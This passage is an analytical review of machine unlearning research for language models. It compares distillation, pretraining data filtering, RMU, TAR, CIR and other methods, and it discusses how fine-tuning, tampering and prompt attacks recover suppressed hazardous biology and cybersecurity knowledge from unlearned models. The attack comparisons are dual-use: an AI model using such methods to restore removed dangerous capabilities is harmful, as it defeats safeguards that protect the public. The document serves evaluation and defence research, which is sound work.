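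The results on WMDP are less convincing. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, which Google had trained on two trillion tokens. They unlearned hazardous biology or cybersecurity knowledge with maximum entropy or RMU, then damaged the weights with α = 0.25 and no noise. Without noise, the damage only shrinks every weight by a quarter, which multiplying by 4/3 would reverse exactly. Any removal therefore had to come from the distillation, which used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the original amount.

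UNDO slowed relearning in every combination of topic and unlearning method, against the most effective of seven attack set-ups for each model. But it also reduced general ability: the original model scored 55% on MMLU and the repaired model 49%. Stronger damage lowered the score after repair much further, to 37% at α = 0.35 and to 25%, the chance level, at α = 0.6. Other methods offered a similar trade-off between robustness and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute this loss to the short repair, and expect that a developer with the full pretraining data and more computing power would do better. Their smaller experiments make this plausible, since repair at α = 0.6 used a share of the pretraining data more than a thousand times as large as the Gemma repair did, but they did not test it on Gemma.

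### How a model that never saw the data responds to attack

Filtering the pretraining data directly produces a reference model that never trained on the target material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such models by filtering out text on hazardous biology. Each model has 6.9 billion weights, about the size of the models in most unlearning studies. They trained each on 550 billion tokens, and the last 50 billion were higher-quality text, including many scientific papers.

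Their filter has two stages. The first is a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from WMDP's hazardous biology papers. Any document containing at least two of the terms goes on to a small classifier, which determines whether it is about the hazardous topics. The "strong" filter skips the classifier and discards every document the blocklist flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in the last. The "weak" filter uses the classifier only in the last stage of training. Even with the classifier in both training stages, filtering added only 0.83% to training computation.

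These are the models' accuracies before any attack:

| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Without shortcut questions | Options scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models score about 40% on the full benchmark, where guessing would get 25%, but many WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option gets 46% right, and that three other models could answer 405 of the questions correctly without seeing the question text. The second column leaves those questions out. In the third, the model rates each answer without seeing the other options, and the filtered models score about 25%. So a WMDP score somewhat above chance doesn't show that a model has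 hazardous knowledge. The filter may also have missed some relevant text. Its blocklist caught 98% of the hazardous documents in a test set, but most of those were scientific papers or versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams or articles, so it may miss more on ordinary web pages.

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on WMDP's hazardous biology papers for two epochs, or about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took 17 hours on two processors. Łucki and colleagues had used at most 3,000 steps on 1,000 samples. To compare filtering with post-training methods, O'Brien and colleagues also attacked versions of the unfiltered model protected with circuit breakers, with and without latent adversarial training.

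Before the fine-tuning attack, circuit breakers had lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering had. But according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary on EleutherAI's blog, a little fine-tuning returned the circuit-breaker model to the unfiltered model's level. The filtered models' scores also rose, but they were still noticeably below the unfiltered model's at the end of the attack. O'Brien and colleagues put filtering's advantage over post-training methods at more than an order of magnitude.

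The models differed even more clearly after fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, which has little to do with hazardous biology. The filtered models did not improve, while the circuit-breaker models quickly recovered. The circuit-breaker models can't have learned the answers from Wikipedia, so this is good evidence that circuit breakers had hidden the knowledge and that the filtered models didn't have it.

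The attack was large, but a stronger one was possible. O'Brien and colleagues used a single learning rate and averaged four runs, two that changed all the weights and two that used LoRA. An attacker would try other settings and keep the best run. They acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many in absolute terms, and that someone able to run 100 steps could easily run more. They expect good training data to be harder to get than extra steps, since experts would have to collect it.

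Filtered models can still use information in the prompt. When the prompt included a paper abstract containing the answer, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model. Circuit breakers prevented this, but none of the defences, alone or combined, held up when the model was fine-tuned and then given the abstract with each question.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested how the effect of filtering changes with model size. To keep medical knowledge out of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, they deleted individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they filtered whole documents, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods had a larger effect in larger models. Rathi and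 Radford also report that their filtered model was ten times as robust to fine-tuning attacks as a model treated with a leading unlearning method. Their models are smaller than those of O'Brien and colleagues, so the trend still needs testing at the size of current commercial models.

### Why eventual recovery does not prove hiding

The never-trained models improved under attack because they learned the material during the attack. The reference model in the language experiment began to learn Korean when Lee and colleagues trained it on Korean, and O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on the kind of papers the WMDP questions came from. No method can stop a capable model from learning a subject it is taught thoroughly. Casper's statement in a University of Oxford announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training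 attempts" is stronger than the evidence supports. In its own summary, EleutherAI says it doesn't expect filtering to withstand fine-tuning on an arbitrary amount of high-quality data.

If an unlearned model recovers knowledge after a long attack that trains it on related data, the recovery alone doesn't show that the knowledge was hidden. The evaluator also needs to know how fast a model never trained on the material would learn it from the same data. If the unlearned model learns it faster, that suggests some of the knowledge was still in its weights. If both models learn at the same rate, the attack provides no evidence of hidden knowledge, although a different attack might.

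Evaluators need the reference most when they run long attacks on the forgotten subject itself. They need it much less when they attack with a few unrelated samples or use retraining on T (RTT), because the attack data reveals few or none of the answers.

O'Brien and colleagues found a less obvious example in attacks that change a model's activations. They optimized the changes on 32 questions and tested them on others. The changes raised the filtered models' multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, but didn't work when the models rated each answer separately. The researchers suspect that the attack taught the models general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An evaluator who saw only the multiple-choice result might have concluded that the knowledge was hidden in the models.

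Reference models like these are rarely available. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models are weaker than other open models of similar size. Nobody outside Meta could easily produce a version of Llama 3 8B that had never seen hazardous biology. Researchers who apply unlearning to such models have to use indirect controls, or a reference model of a different design, whose learning speed may differ for other reasons.

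### Whether this counts as unlearning

Filtered pretraining isn't unlearning, because it doesn't start from a trained model. Distillation is harder to classify. It starts from a trained model and an ordinary unlearning run, but the released model has new weights, and training them takes as many steps as the original pretraining. Rathi and Radford list distillation among the methods that shape a model during pretraining, separately from unlearning. UNDO lies in between, and α determines how closely it resembles retraining.

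Critics of current unlearning can therefore accept these results and keep their main claim. If reliable removal requires a new model, the results confirm that adjusting the old one is not enough. The compute needed to train a new model also matters in practice, since unlearning was meant to avoid repeated retraining.

Lee and colleagues concede that distillation takes considerably more compute than fine-tuning, but expect the extra compute to be justified when robust removal is critical. They also point out that many developers already distil their models to make them cheaper to run. For these developers, unlearning before distillation adds very little compute.

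This is a good reply for the smaller models in a product line, which developers often distil from a larger one. It doesn't help with the larger model, which keeps its original weights and any knowledge that unlearning left in them. To release that model without that knowledge, a developer would need another full training run.

In that case, filtering may be the better use of the money. Lee and colleagues argue that distillation needs very few labels, whereas filtering requires labelling all the pretraining data, which they consider often infeasible. But O'Brien and colleagues labelled more than 400 million documents automatically for less than 1% of the cost of training. Distillation still has an advantage when a developer has the trained model but no longer has the original data, though UNDO's results on Gemma suggest that it is difficult to repair a model with substitute text.

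## Measuring removal by degree

An unlearned model can lose only part of what it knew about a topic, so removal is a matter of degree. Deeb and Roger's definition of removal allows for this because it is stated in terms of information, which comes in amounts. If the weights justify 80% confidence that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and not 1949, they supply about 0.28 of the one bit needed to settle the question, so the answer has been only partly removed.

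Deeb and Roger also state their main result as a ratio, and conclude that the methods they tested "remove a small ratio of information". Much of the dispute is therefore about how small that ratio is and how it differs between methods.

### Correcting the recovery rate for guessing

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after the attack divided by the original model's accuracy. It doesn't correct for guessing. If guessing scores 25% and the original model scores 60%, the recovery rate is 42% even when the knowledge has been completely removed. If the original model scores 40%, it is 63%. Recovery rates from an easy test and a hard one are therefore not comparable.

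Subtracting chance from the scale solves both problems. Let A be accuracy after the attack and c the chance level. The share withheld is the part of the original model's knowledge that the attack fails to bring back:

$$\text{Share withheld} = \frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - c}$$

It is 0 if the attack brings the unlearned model level with the original, and 1 if the unlearned model is still guessing. The formula has a simple interpretation. Suppose a model knows a fraction k of the answers and guesses at the rest. Its accuracy is then

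$$A = k + (1-k)\,c$$

Solving for k and substituting gives

$$\text{Share withheld} = 1 - \frac{k_{\text{unlearned}}}{k_{\text{original}}}$$

So a share of 30% means that the attack failed to restore three in ten of the answers that the original model knew.

With an original score of 60%, Deeb and Roger's recovery rate of 88% corresponds to a share withheld of 21%. They put the uncertainty in their results at up to 5.5 points of accuracy, which is 16 points of share in this example, so the true share could be from about 5% to 37%.

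### Eight methods against eleven attacks

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the largest set of scores to which the formula applies in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn WMDP's biology material from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with 1,600 passages as the forget set. They saved eight versions of the model during each run and added one model that the developers of tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) had released, for a total of 65 models.

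Six of the eight methods are gradient difference, RMU, RMU with latent adversarial training, RepNoise, TAR and representation rerouting (the method behind circuit breakers). The other two are ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) and PB&J (PullBack & proJect). ELM trains the model to respond like one that doesn't know the topic. PB&J adds projections that damage performance on the forget set while changing other outputs as little as possible.

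Che and colleagues attacked every model in eleven ways. Five attacks change only the prompt, using methods such as automated searches for adversarial text and a handwritten introduction that presents the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key. The other six change the model itself. Two disturb its internal values, one deletes the least important 15% of the weights, and three fine-tune it. The fine-tuning runs were short. The paper describes them as using at most 16 steps and 128 examples, although its list of settings goes up to 50 steps and 400 examples.

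The table gives the accuracy after the most effective tampering attack and the share withheld under each class of attack. Each share is calculated against the original model's accuracy under the same class of attack, which was 71% after its best tampering attack and 75% after its best prompt attack. MT-Bench rates long written answers, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Accuracy after tampering | Share withheld, prompts | Share withheld, tampering | MT-Bench |
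|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71% | – | – | 0.78 |
| TAR | 36% | 92% | 76% | 0.12 |
| RMU | 57% | 82% | 30% | 0.68 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 64% | 72% | 15% | 0.71 |
| PB&J | 64% | 86% | 15% | 0.78 |
| RepNoise | 65% | 90% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Representation rerouting | 66% | 94% | 11% | 0.76 |
| Gradient difference | 67% | 96% | 9% | 0.13 |
| ELM | 71% | 74% | 0% | 0.76 |

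The paper concludes that all the methods could be attacked successfully. This is true, since for every model some attack raised the score by at least eight points, but the methods ranged from one that withheld nothing to one that withheld three quarters. The published scores are whole percentages, and one point of accuracy is about two points of share, so the methods between 9% and 15% are effectively tied. RMU, at 30%, is clearly above them. Adding latent adversarial training, which prepares a model for disturbances in its hidden states, did not improve on plain RMU here. The model trained this way had also forgotten less before any attack (32% accuracy, against 26% for plain RMU).

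Che and colleagues define their own chance-corrected measure, the unlearning score. It is the drop in biology accuracy minus the loss of general ability, divided by the original model's margin over chance. They calculate it before any attack, when representation rerouting and ELM score highest, at 0.96 and 0.95, and TAR scores lowest, at 0.09. Under tampering, ELM ranks last and TAR ranks first. They also used this score to choose which saved version of each method to report, so the table covers the versions that scored best before an attack, and other versions might have withheld more under attack.

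Recovery was often quick. A single training step on 64 passages of ordinary biology raised accuracy by more than 25 points, over half of the original model's margin over chance, for six of the eight methods.

Prompt attacks make unlearning look much more effective than tampering does, and this holds well beyond the eight models in the table. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. On 60 of the 65, fine-tuning did at least as well as a proprietary prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. An evaluator with time for only one class of attack will usually get a more cautious estimate of removal from fine-tuning.

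### Separating removal from general damage

Part of TAR's 76% may reflect general damage to the model, which weakened its knowledge of hazardous biology along with its other abilities. The model's MT-Bench score had fallen from 0.78 to 0.12, and Che and colleagues found that it often struggled to write fluently. Its MMLU accuracy had dropped from 64% to 54%, a loss of 26% of the original model's margin over chance.

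Damage is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The gradient difference model was equally damaged, with 0.13 on MT-Bench and 52% on MMLU, yet an attack brought its biology score back to 67%. TAR may also have been harder to attack because it removed knowledge, or because it trains for resistance to fine-tuning. Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness "unremarkable" because of its poor utility, which seems slightly too dismissive given the comparison with gradient difference.

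By contrast, general damage explains little of PB&J's 15%, because its MMLU score fell by one point and its MT-Bench score did not change.

The 25% floor may also be too low for WMDP. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues still scored about 40% on the full set of biology questions. If a Llama model that had never learned the material but was otherwise undamaged would also score 40%, RMU's share rises from 30% to 45%, and TAR's rises to 113%. A share above 100% means that the unlearned model did worse than such a model would, which removal alone can't explain. The 40% is only a rough guide because it comes from different and weaker models, but the result for TAR agrees with the other signs of damage.

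### Shares for CIR and MCU

Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) and Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), the two methods that try to change only what is specific to the target facts, do much better on this scale. Xiao and colleagues don't give a score for the original model after retraining on T (RTT), so the shares below use its score without an attack.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
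|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 9% | 36% | 9% |
| MLP breaking | 6% | 13% | 39% |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 63% | 88% | 67% |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 80% | 96% | 86% |

The missing baseline matters because an attack can also raise scores by teaching the model the test format. On biology, the model that Xiao and colleagues unlearned with gradient ascent scored 69.0% after the attack, while the original scored 64.0% without one. The unlearned model's share withheld would be −13%, but an amount of knowledge can't be negative. The original would probably have scored higher after the attack too.

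The effect on the strong methods is small. The formula is equivalent to

$$\text{Share withheld} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{unlearned}} - c}{A_{\text{original}} - c}$$

so a mistake in the original's score only rescales the part that the attack recovered. With 69% as the baseline on biology, the combined method moves from 96% to 97%, while MLP breaking without CIR moves from 13% to 23%. The uncertainty is largest for the methods that withhold least.

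The combined method achieved these shares with little general damage, lowering MMLU by at most 1.3 points on any of the three sets. This supports a claim of partial removal much better than TAR's result does, although the two tests differ. Xiao and colleagues unlearned sentences that stated the tested facts and measured the average probability of the right answer on a few dozen questions. Che and colleagues unlearned biology papers and used a much larger test, and their attack was shorter than RTT's 100 epochs.

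CIR's share depends heavily on how the developer runs the method, so the 88% for biology is not fixed. When Sondej and Yang left out training on the retain set but kept the same strict limit on disruption, accuracy after the attack was 51% on biology and 41% on cybersecurity. Against the same unattacked baseline, those are shares of roughly 33% for biology and 51% for cybersecurity.

### Limits of a single percentage

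The share withheld is an upper bound on removal, because an attack no one has tried yet could lower it. With 24% accuracy before any attack, ELM appeared to have lost everything. The best prompt attack reduced the share withheld to 74%, and the best tampering attack reduced it to zero. For the combination of CIR and MCU on biology, the share falls from 96% to 92% when the attacker matches the original model's activations instead of using RTT.

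The bound fails if the attack teaches the model the answers. Accuracy then rises even without stored knowledge, and the share can drop below the amount of knowledge that unlearning removed.

An average also can't show whether a model kept a few facts intact or many in weakened form. The combined method scored 31.6% on cybersecurity, on a test set of about 41 questions. The model could get that score by knowing four answers with certainty and guessing at the other 37, or by giving the right option a probability of 31.6% on every question and each of the others 22.8%. An attacker would get four reliable facts in the first case and only a slight preference for the right answer to each question in the second.

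The two cases also differ in how much information the model supplies. Identifying the right answer among four equally likely options takes two bits. If the model knows 9% of the answers and nothing about the rest, it supplies about 0.18 bits per question on average. If its knowledge is spread evenly across the questions, it gives the right answer the same average probability but supplies only 0.016 bits, about a tenth as much. The share withheld therefore measures test performance, and only loosely measures the mutual information in Deeb and Roger's definition.

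Results for individual questions can help separate these cases. In Sondej and Yang's test of CIR on cybersecurity, the attack raised accuracy on 21 of 28 questions. Recovery was therefore widespread, although some of those questions are easy to guess.

### Unlearned and residual information

Another approach estimates information directly from a model's internal representations. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, compare the representations of the same text before and after unlearning. Let Y be a label that is 1 if the text belongs to the forget set and 0 if it doesn't. Let Z be the representation of the text in each model. They divide the information about Y as follows:

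$$I(Y;\,Z_{\text{original}}) = I_{\text{unlearned}} + I_{\text{residual}}$$

$$I(Y;\,Z_{\text{unlearned}}) = I_{\text{residual}} + I_{\text{new}}$$

Residual knowledge is information that both the original and the unlearned model carry, and unlearned knowledge is information that only the original carries. A third term covers information that only the unlearned model carries. If the original's representations held 0.9 bits about the label and 0.6 of those bits were residual, unlearning would have removed a third of that information.

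Two equations can't determine three unknowns, so one of the terms needs a separate estimate. Goel and colleagues train two simple classifiers, or probes, on the final hidden layer, one for each model. Both probes have to predict the label, and a penalty pushes them to make the same prediction on every text. The better they can do while agreeing, the more information the two models share:

$$I_{\text{residual}} = H(Y) - \text{lowest average prediction loss}$$

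H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the representations.

Goel and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and on MUSE, which uses news articles and Harry Potter material. Probes could still identify forget-set texts after every major unlearning method the team tried. They also report that models with more residual knowledge are more vulnerable to known reconstruction attacks, which suggests that the measure captures something an attacker can use.

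The form of Fano's inequality cited to infer an amount of information from a probe's success is uninformative for a label with two values, because its lower bound on the error rate is never above zero. A sharper form does support the inference. If half the texts belong to the forget set and a probe is wrong 10% of the time, the representations must hold at least 0.53 bits of information about the label.

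The probe's success does not by itself show that the facts survive, because its label records only whether a text was in the forget set. Forget-set texts may differ from other texts in subject or style, and a probe could then distinguish them using the hidden states of a model that was trained on neither. Unlearning can make the difference more visible. RMU pushes the hidden states of forget-set text in one particular direction, which should make such text easy to recognize whether or not the facts survive. Testing the probe on a model that was never trained on either kind of text would show how much of its success has nothing to do with memory.

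A probe can miss knowledge too, because it reads what the model computes for a given text and doesn't register facts in the weights that don't affect that computation. Deeb and Roger raised this objection to earlier probes of RMU models. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives a lower bound on residual knowledge, and they call a high value a red flag. They also suggest that a value near zero could certify unlearning, but a model with a lower bound of zero could still retain any amount of knowledge.

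### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

General damage raises the share withheld, so it makes sense to measure both at once. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this by classifying unlearned models in two ways. Forgetting is reversible if brief relearning nearly restores performance on the forget set, and catastrophic if performance on the retain set has collapsed as well.

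| | Relearning restores the forget set | The loss persists |
|---|---|---|
| Retain set holds up | Reversible, non-catastrophic | Irreversible, non-catastrophic |
| Retain set collapses | Reversible, catastrophic | Irreversible, catastrophic |

The goal of unlearning is irreversible, non-catastrophic forgetting. Xu and colleagues find this exceptionally hard to achieve and report one case that seems to qualify. When they unlearned a single batch of scientific abstracts and computer code from Yi-6B, a model with six billion weights, the forgetting was usually reversible and non-catastrophic. For example, gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting from the original model on other text lowered accuracy on the forget set from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of training on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

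Repeated requests did more damage, and some models collapsed on both sets after a series of up to 100 unlearning runs. Relearning completely restored some of these models, so the underlying knowledge can remain even after a total collapse in test scores, but others never recovered. Only relearning worked on the collapsed models that could be restored. Prompt attacks, jailbreaks, worked examples in the prompt and lower-precision weights all failed.

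The categories help identify false successes. A model that resists relearning but has also lost its general abilities counts as catastrophic, and TAR's scores are closer to those cases than to the goal. However, the classification replaces a scale with two yes-or-no decisions. Xu and colleagues define reversible forgetting as a remaining loss near zero and irreversible forgetting as one far above zero, without giving a numerical threshold. Reporting the remaining loss itself would lose no information. Their remaining loss is the numerator of the share withheld, except that they use the original model's score before any attack.

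Whether forgetting counts as reversible also depends on the data used for relearning. Xu and colleagues use a relearning set the same size as the forget set, drawn from the forget set itself, from related retain-set text or from unrelated text. The forget set restores performance with the fewest samples. That is the worst case for a defender, but the model could also be learning the texts afresh. Recovery from unrelated text is slower, but it is much better evidence that the knowledge had survived.

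Researchers supplement tests of unlearning with measures of how far a model's representations have moved, such as the distance between the original and unlearned models' activations along their main directions of variation. These measures help explain misleading test scores, since a small change near the model's output can ruin its answers while leaving the representations in earlier layers intact. However, they don't measure how much knowledge was lost, because general damage to the model also moves its representations.

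### Relearning speed against a reference

The number of training steps that a model needs to regain a skill is another natural measure of degree. Deeb and Roger object that it has no reliable baseline, but a never-trained reference can supply one. Let t be the number of steps needed to reach some chosen accuracy on the same data:

$$\text{Relative relearning time} = \frac{t_{\text{unlearned}}}{t_{\text{never trained}}}$$

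A value near 0 means almost all the knowledge remained, and a value of 1 means the unlearned model had no head start. Values above 1 suggest the model is damaged or has a defence against fine-tuning, such as BECON. The ratio can also depend on the target accuracy the evaluator chooses, so a pair of full learning curves, like those Lee and colleagues drew for Korean and arithmetic, is more informative than one number.

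The same reference improves the share withheld. Its score after the attack can replace chance in the formula:

$$\frac{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{unlearned}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{never trained}}}$$

This version corrects for easy questions and for anything the attack teaches, because both also raise the reference's score. It is the better measure when a suitable reference exists.

### Whether a small remainder matters

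Critics of current unlearning can accept all of this and still argue that partial removal may not be enough for hazardous knowledge. If a method withholds 90% of a thousand dangerous facts, an attacker still gets a hundred. The danger depends on which facts those are, since one that anyone can find in a textbook adds little, but one missing from public sources could add a great deal. This difference is lost in an average, which gives every question the same weight.

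Partial removal may still be useful, because a complicated project needs many facts and losing one can be enough to stop it. Suppose a project depends on five facts and a method withholds 80%, so that each fact has a 20% chance of surviving. If the facts survive independently, the chance that all five do is about one in 3,000. Weakened facts may also be of little practical use. A slight preference for the right option helps an attacker who already has a list of four candidates much more than one who has to ask an open question.

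That calculation is optimistic, because facts on the same topic probably tend to survive together and attackers can look up some of what the model has lost. Partial removal makes misuse harder, but a benchmark percentage doesn't show by how much. WMDP deliberately leaves out the most sensitive material. Che and colleagues compared their models' WMDP biology scores with results on a separate test of potentially dangerous biology from the UK AI Security Institute and found a correlation of 0.64. Once they allowed for that correlation, most tampering attacks' success on WMDP was only weakly related to the models' results on the other test. The share withheld on WMDP may therefore be a poor estimate of the share withheld of the knowledge that developers most want to remove.

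## Whether the methods that failed were representative and well tuned

The claim that unlearning only hides knowledge rests mainly on tests of a few methods from 2024 or earlier. Some later papers extend the claim to all methods, which assumes that the tested methods are typical and that poor tuning didn't cause their failures. The evidence supports the assumption about tuning fairly well, at least for RMU, but it doesn't support the assumption that the methods are typical.

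### How the claim widened

Deeb and Roger describe the scope of their result differently across their paper. In the abstract, they report what fine-tuning recovers from "current unlearning methods". In their list of contributions, they limit this to the methods they evaluated, applied to facts from pretraining, with performance on other tasks preserved. In the conclusion, they write only of "the tested unlearning methods".

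Their choice of methods was reasonable for October 2024. They considered RMU the state of the art for hazardous knowledge, and gradient difference was a standard baseline. They added RepNoise in an appendix and left out tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) because TAR's developers had reported a weakness. They did not test NPO or circuit breakers, though both already existed.

Sondej and Yang, who developed Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), drop the qualification and write in their related work section that "all existing unlearning techniques are easily reversed". They cite Deeb and Roger, Łucki and colleagues, and a 2024 paper by Aengus Lynch and others. These studies tested about half a dozen methods in total. Sondej and Yang also say that Deeb and Roger observed "near-zero robustness", although a recovery rate of 88% can leave about a fifth of the original model's knowledge unrecovered.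 Their own results show that CIR resists the same attack far better, so their claim about all existing techniques was no longer true once CIR was published.

In the abstract of their 2026 survey, Shankar and colleagues first say that none of the families of methods they reviewed achieves true forgetting. Two sentences later, they drop that limit and list "the absence of methods that achieve true forgetting" among the field's open challenges. Their search of preprints required titles to contain both "unlearn" and a term for language models. That search would have missed papers such as *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, though they also searched abstracts in another database and added papers by hand.

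The survey's standard, equivalence to retraining, is also much stricter than a test of whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. A method that removed 95% of the targeted knowledge would still fail the survey's standard, so the verdict of "no true forgetting" is not a claim that unlearning only hides knowledge.

The tested methods were probably representative of what developers used at the time. Shankar and colleagues report that gradient-based methods dominate the field because they fit existing training pipelines and scale to large models. But tests of popular methods can't show how well the best possible method would work.

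### How hard each side searched

Deeb and Roger put considerable effort into the attack. They ran retraining on T (RTT) for six epochs at each of six learning rates, each double the last. They measured accuracy after every epoch, and each reported score is the best of up to 36 measurements. They had also compared several versions of the attack's loss and kept the one that recovered the most.

Picking the highest of many noisy measurements raises the reported accuracy slightly. If Deeb and Roger picked the original model's score the same way, the denominator of the recovery rate rises too, and most of the effect cancels out.

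They searched less widely when tuning the unlearning methods. For each method, they adjusted one coefficient, the weight on preserving other abilities, until they had a good balance between forgetting and retention. They also compared several formats for the forget-set text and chose plain sentences, which worked best across methods. Computing the loss only on the words that mattered, such as the year in a sentence about an event, made no significant difference. They don't report a similar search over which layers to change, when to stop, or other forms of the loss.

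One of their experiments reversed this imbalance. They needed an extensive search and many trials to build a model that hid some birthdays and not others, while RTT recovered the birthdays without repeated attempts. But they were searching for settings that hide facts, so the search doesn't show whether equal effort could have found settings that remove them.

Poor tuning by the attackers probably does not explain why RMU and RepNoise failed, because the attacks also worked on models that the methods' own developers supplied. RMU's developers had not tuned their model to resist fine-tuning, but they had good reason to tune it well for unlearning.

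### Why searching over attacks is not enough

Deeb and Roger's ideal is to search over both attacks and unlearning methods. An attacker who has the weights can try many learning rates and needs only one to work. An evaluator who tries only one setting may narrowly miss one that works, as the tests of RepNoise showed, and the unlearning method then looks safer than it is. A worst-case test should therefore search over attacks as thoroughly as possible.

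An incomplete search over methods makes unlearning in general look worse than it is. If three methods all end up near the original accuracy, the best possible method does at least as well as those three, and it could do far better. Testing more methods, or tuning the same ones further, can reduce the lowest accuracy found but cannot increase it.

Different claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Unlearning methods | Attacks |
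|---|---|---|
| This model still contains the knowledge | The one used on it | One that succeeds |
| Unlearning only hides knowledge | All of them | One that succeeds against each |
| Unlearning can remove knowledge | One | None that succeeds |

Deeb and Roger have strong evidence for the first claim about each model they attacked. Nobody has done the search over methods that the second claim requires. The third claim is hard to establish because nobody can try every attack.

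Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, makes a related complaint about AI security as a whole. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across models, datasets and attackers who adapt to it. Zhang argues that because defensive claims are "implicitly universal" and attack claims "need only be existential", attack papers are easier to publish and the literature has too few usable defences.

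The higher standard for defences is justified when a developer promises safety. If a company releases a model's weights and says the dangerous knowledge is gone, that claim has to hold against every attacker. But the same reasoning applies to researchers who break three methods and conclude that unlearning doesn't work, because their claim also covers methods they never tried.

Zhang's figures don't show that unlearning research in particular neglects defences. Across 16 review papers on AI security, Zhang counted 644 distinct attack papers and 518 defence papers. Of two surveys of machine unlearning, one cites 20 attack papers and 6 defence papers, while the other cites 14 attack papers and 68 defence papers. Zhang also concedes that a field may need to map its weaknesses before it can build good defences. The early attacks on unlearning did this by exposing a problem that hadn't shown up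 in ordinary test scores.

### How much tuning changes the ranking of methods

Unlearning methods are unusually sensitive to their settings. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UnlearningSoup*, needed up to seven rounds of tuning to find good settings in one case, and six more when they switched to another model or dataset. They also found that developers can't tell when to stop training from the loss alone, because it changed steadily during a run while the balance between forgetting and retention first improved and then got worse.

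Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, tuned every method by the same procedure. For each method, their program started from the settings its developers recommended and chose each new setting based on earlier results. Each method got 50 trials on TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, and 20 on RWKU, a benchmark about real public figures. They then scored the tuned models by the percentage drop in answer quality on the forget set minus the percentage drop on the retain set. For the forget set, they took the model's best answer across several rewordings of each question, with and without related examples in the prompt.

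The paper on Alternating Token-Weighted Unlearning (ATWU) found that strong older methods are "often obscured by limited tuning budgets". With proper tuning, RMU scored 85.9 on TOFU. Only two of the other eight methods scored higher, and one of those had started to produce very repetitive text. ATWU scored highest, at 91.7. RMU also beat several newer methods, which, according to the paper, contradicts the earlier literature.

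This shows how misleading an untuned baseline can be, but it doesn't overturn the attack results. Rewording a question or adding examples to the prompt doesn't change the weights, so an RMU model could score well here even if fine-tuning would restore its knowledge. The ranking also depends on the benchmark, so a method that looks representative of the best available on one may be among the weakest on another. Even after tuning, gradient difference scored 22.4 on TOFU and 45.2 on RWKU, while NPO scored 43.0 on TOFU and 8.5 on RWKU.

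Another of their experiments bears on the attempt by Deeb and Roger to compute the loss only on the words that matter. Yüce and colleagues gave a small model correct labels for the words in each forget-set answer that carried the targeted information. With the ordinary gradient ascent loss on those words and a retain loss, it scored only 39.5. They then replaced gradient ascent with a loss that stops pushing once a word is improbable enough. If p is the probability the model gives to the word, the new loss is

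$$L = p^{\beta}\,\log p$$

This loss is lowest at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, which is about 0.7% when β is 0.2. With this loss, the same labels gave a score of 86.2. Selecting the right words helped a great deal, but only with a suitable loss. Deeb and Roger tried word selection with gradient difference and with training on false statements, so their negative result may reflect those losses more than the selection itself. But Deeb and Roger also used different facts and a harder test, and we can't tell from Yüce and colleagues' scores whether the improvement would survive RTT.

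A common tuning procedure takes a lot of resources once it includes an attack. Yüce and colleagues tuned on a cheap substitute for their main score because a single final evaluation cost about $180 in fees for the language model that graded the answers. An evaluator who tried 50 settings of one method against Deeb and Roger's attack, RTT, would need six learning rates and two choices of V for each setting, or 600 fine-tuning runs. Deeb and Roger list the compute RTT requires among its limitations. That is a good reason not to run such a search for every method, but it doesn't justify making claims as if the search had been done.

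### Forgetting before and after the 0.1% threshold

Sondej and Yang propose that Deeb and Roger's result is due to the methods themselves, not just their settings. They did 50 unlearning runs on WMDP's cybersecurity questions and attacked each resulting model by fine-tuning. They divided each run at the point where the model's loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The attack usually reversed the forgetting that came after that point, but it never restored accuracy lost before it.

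They conclude that the amount of disruption determines whether forgetting lasts. Deeb and Roger allowed much more disruption, so if that is right, nearly all their models' forgetting was reversible.

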